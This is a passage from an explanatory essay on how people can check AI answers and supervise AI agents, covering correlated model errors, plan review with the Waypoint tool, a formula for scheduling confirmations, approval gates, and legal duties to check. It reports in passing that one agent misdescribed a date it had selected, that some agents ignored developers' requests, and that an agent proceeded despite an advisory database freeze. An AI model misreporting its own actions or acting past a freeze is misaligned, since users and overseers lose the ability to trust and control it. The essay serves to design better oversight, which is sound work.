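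Having many models vote doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Some of the shortfall must come from weaker models outvoting the best one, and a panel of equally good models might do better. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges gave only about two votes' worth of independent information.

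Checking an answer with a second person may help more than checking it with a second model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If all the forecasters are equally good, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% at 0.2. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

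More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that a second model rarely repeated the first one's consistent errors. The results may differ because of the form of the question. When two models judge whether a claim is true or false, they can be wrong in only one way, so their errors always match. If each writes its own answer instead, their errors can differ, and a mismatch can reveal a mistake. It therefore seems better to ask the second model the original question, without showing it the first answer, than to ask it, "Is this right?"

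Gorbett and colleagues also use a contradiction test that needs no answer key. They ask a model to judge two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one also passes, so passing is weak evidence that its answers are correct.

Giving the second model a search tool can make it a much better checker, because a page it finds is evidence from outside both models. The improvement depends on the page and on how well the model reads it. AI Overviews, for example, are written by a model with access to search results and still contain unsupported claims. The checker should return the passage it relied on, so that a person can compare the passage with the claim in a few seconds. Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that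 people do check when checking is that easy.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

A good time to check an agent's plan is before it starts work. A wrong assumption may take one sentence to correct at that stage, but correcting it after twenty steps may mean repeating most of them. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents in which suitable plans helped, but poor plans led to worse results than having no plan.

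Their own system, Waypoint, makes plans easier to question. Coding agents usually present a plan as a long chat message, but Waypoint has the agent write it as a file that lists what the agent inspected, what it couldn't reach, and what it is assuming. Each assumption has a label, such as "supported by the code" or "merely asserted". The plan also lists its main decisions, the alternatives it rejected, and conditions the finished work must meet. A developer can comment on any line, reject an assumption, or add a condition, and the agent then revises the plan. Assumptions the developer doesn't reject count as accepted, so the developer doesn't have to confirm each one.

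In November 2026, Felder and colleagues reported a test with 16 developers. Each developer used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager, and used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to plan another. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
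| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average number of test cases the agent added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying it out | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, the developers' requests focused less on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to test it. The agents also followed requests more faithfully than in ordinary plan mode, although the two sets of requests differed. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps, all of which Waypoint specifically tells the agent to do.

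It is less clear whether the software was better. All 32 versions passed every acceptance test, but so did 16 versions that agents built without any plan. The tests didn't cover the user interface, so they could have missed differences there. After using Waypoint, developers scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, yet they were more willing to let the agent proceed (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4). That willingness is reasonable if it comes from having corrected the plan, but risky if the plan only looks more thorough.

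The checking rule justifies another ten minutes of review for a change that could take hours to repair, but not for a small one. The developers' preferences were similar. Fourteen of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one said they would use the faster mode for a small bug fix.

### How often an agent should stop

Checking an agent's work after every step wastes the user's time, but checking only at the end can mean redoing a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that they commonly looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, explained the correction, and waited for the agent to redo everything from there.

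They turned this into a model that chooses when to ask for confirmation. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next confirmation comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Qₘ × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over the steps m from i + 1 to j.

- C is the time it takes to confirm the result, and P is the chance that all the steps since i are right.
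- V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j once the user has verified it.
- Qₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m.
- Dₘ, Fₘ and Rₘ are the times it takes to find that error, explain the correction, and redo the steps from m to j.

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the confirmation points that give the shortest total time. The next table applies the formula to a task with two steps, each right 80% of the time. Confirming a result and inspecting a step each take one minute. The table leaves out the time to explain a correction because it is the same either way.

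| Time to redo one step | Confirm after each step | Confirm only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.5 minutes | 2.95 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 5.95 minutes |

Confirming a step early saves time when the step is slow to redo, because it stops the agent from building on a mistake. The user can wait until the end to check steps that are quick to redo.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, making mistakes taken from real agents. People finished 13.5% faster with the model's confirmation points than when they confirmed only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The study, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, didn't compare the model with a simpler schedule, such as stopping every few steps. The confirmation points would also save less time with an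 agent that makes fewer mistakes.

The model assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong, but some aren't. In the earlier study, an agent chose a hotel that was slightly too expensive but had better transport links, and individual people were inconsistent about whether that was an error. More importantly, the model measures only time and assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by redoing the work. It works for scheduling confirmations while an agent edits a photograph, but transferring money or deleting a database needs a separate rule.

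### What to show, and where to stop

An approval prompt is more useful if it shows the effect of an action instead of the command. In the study of eight people, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it had done. One agent listed 4 July as the start date it had clicked for a trip, but the screen showed 9 July. A user who approved the list would have booked the wrong date. The prompt should therefore show information taken directly from the calendar, file system or bank, not the agent's description.

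If an agent had been acting in Wu's place, the prompt "Spray a soybean herbicide on ten hectares of sesame. This cannot be undone" would have given him the two facts he needed before approving. "Order 12 bottles and book the drone?" would have left out both.

Low-risk actions can share a prompt. Suppose an agent wants to rename 20 files, and each rename has a 2% chance of being wrong, which would lose the user $50. With d at 0.8, checking one file saves 80 cents on average, so a separate prompt that takes $2 worth of attention isn't worth it. A single list of all 20 might take $5 worth of attention and save $16, provided the user still reads it carefully. Fewer prompts should also slow the user's drift towards approving everything.

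Each irreversible action needs its own prompt immediately before it happens, because H is the full damage when an action can't be undone. The prompt must also be able to block the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent able to proceed, from an effective gate, which blocks the action until someone approves it. Lemkin's freeze on changes to his Replit database was advisory. A team can test a gate by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it still goes through.

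These measures work best together, when they let a user make two or three careful decisions instead of a hundred quick ones. The user might review the plan once, let the agent work on a copy, look through a list of the effects, and approve the one step that makes the changes permanent.

### Who has to check

Lawmakers are only beginning to settle who must check a model's answers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The article requires that this oversight be possible, but it doesn't require anyone to check each answer. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an app that gives farming advice probably isn't covered.

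The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the postponement took effect.

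In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires anyone who signs a filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The rule is much older than chatbots, and it applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on it. Some judges have also ordered people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. For invented citations, these orders mostly restate the duty under Rule 11, though they may warn someone who didn't know that a chatbot can make up a case.

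Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), has put part of the duty on the company that provides the AI. A publishing house and its subsidiary brought the case. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It had mixed the publisher up with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

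On 28 May 2026, the court ruled that the Overview was Google's own statement and not just a display of search results, so Google was directly liable. The court also issued an interim injunction against most of the claims. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't free its author from liability. The Overview was complete in itself and gave no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

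The court also pointed out that Google could have compared the Overview with the pages it was based on, and hadn't done so even after the publisher complained. This fits the checking rule well, because one comparison by Google could protect every later reader instead of only the reader who checks. But Google would have to check an enormous number of Overviews, and the court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only once someone complains.

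The ruling may not last. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). A court in Berlin ruled on AI search results days later, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the two courts took different approaches. The Munich case also concerned a company that an Overview had described falsely, so the court didn't have to decide what Google would owe a reader who lost money by acting on a false Overview.
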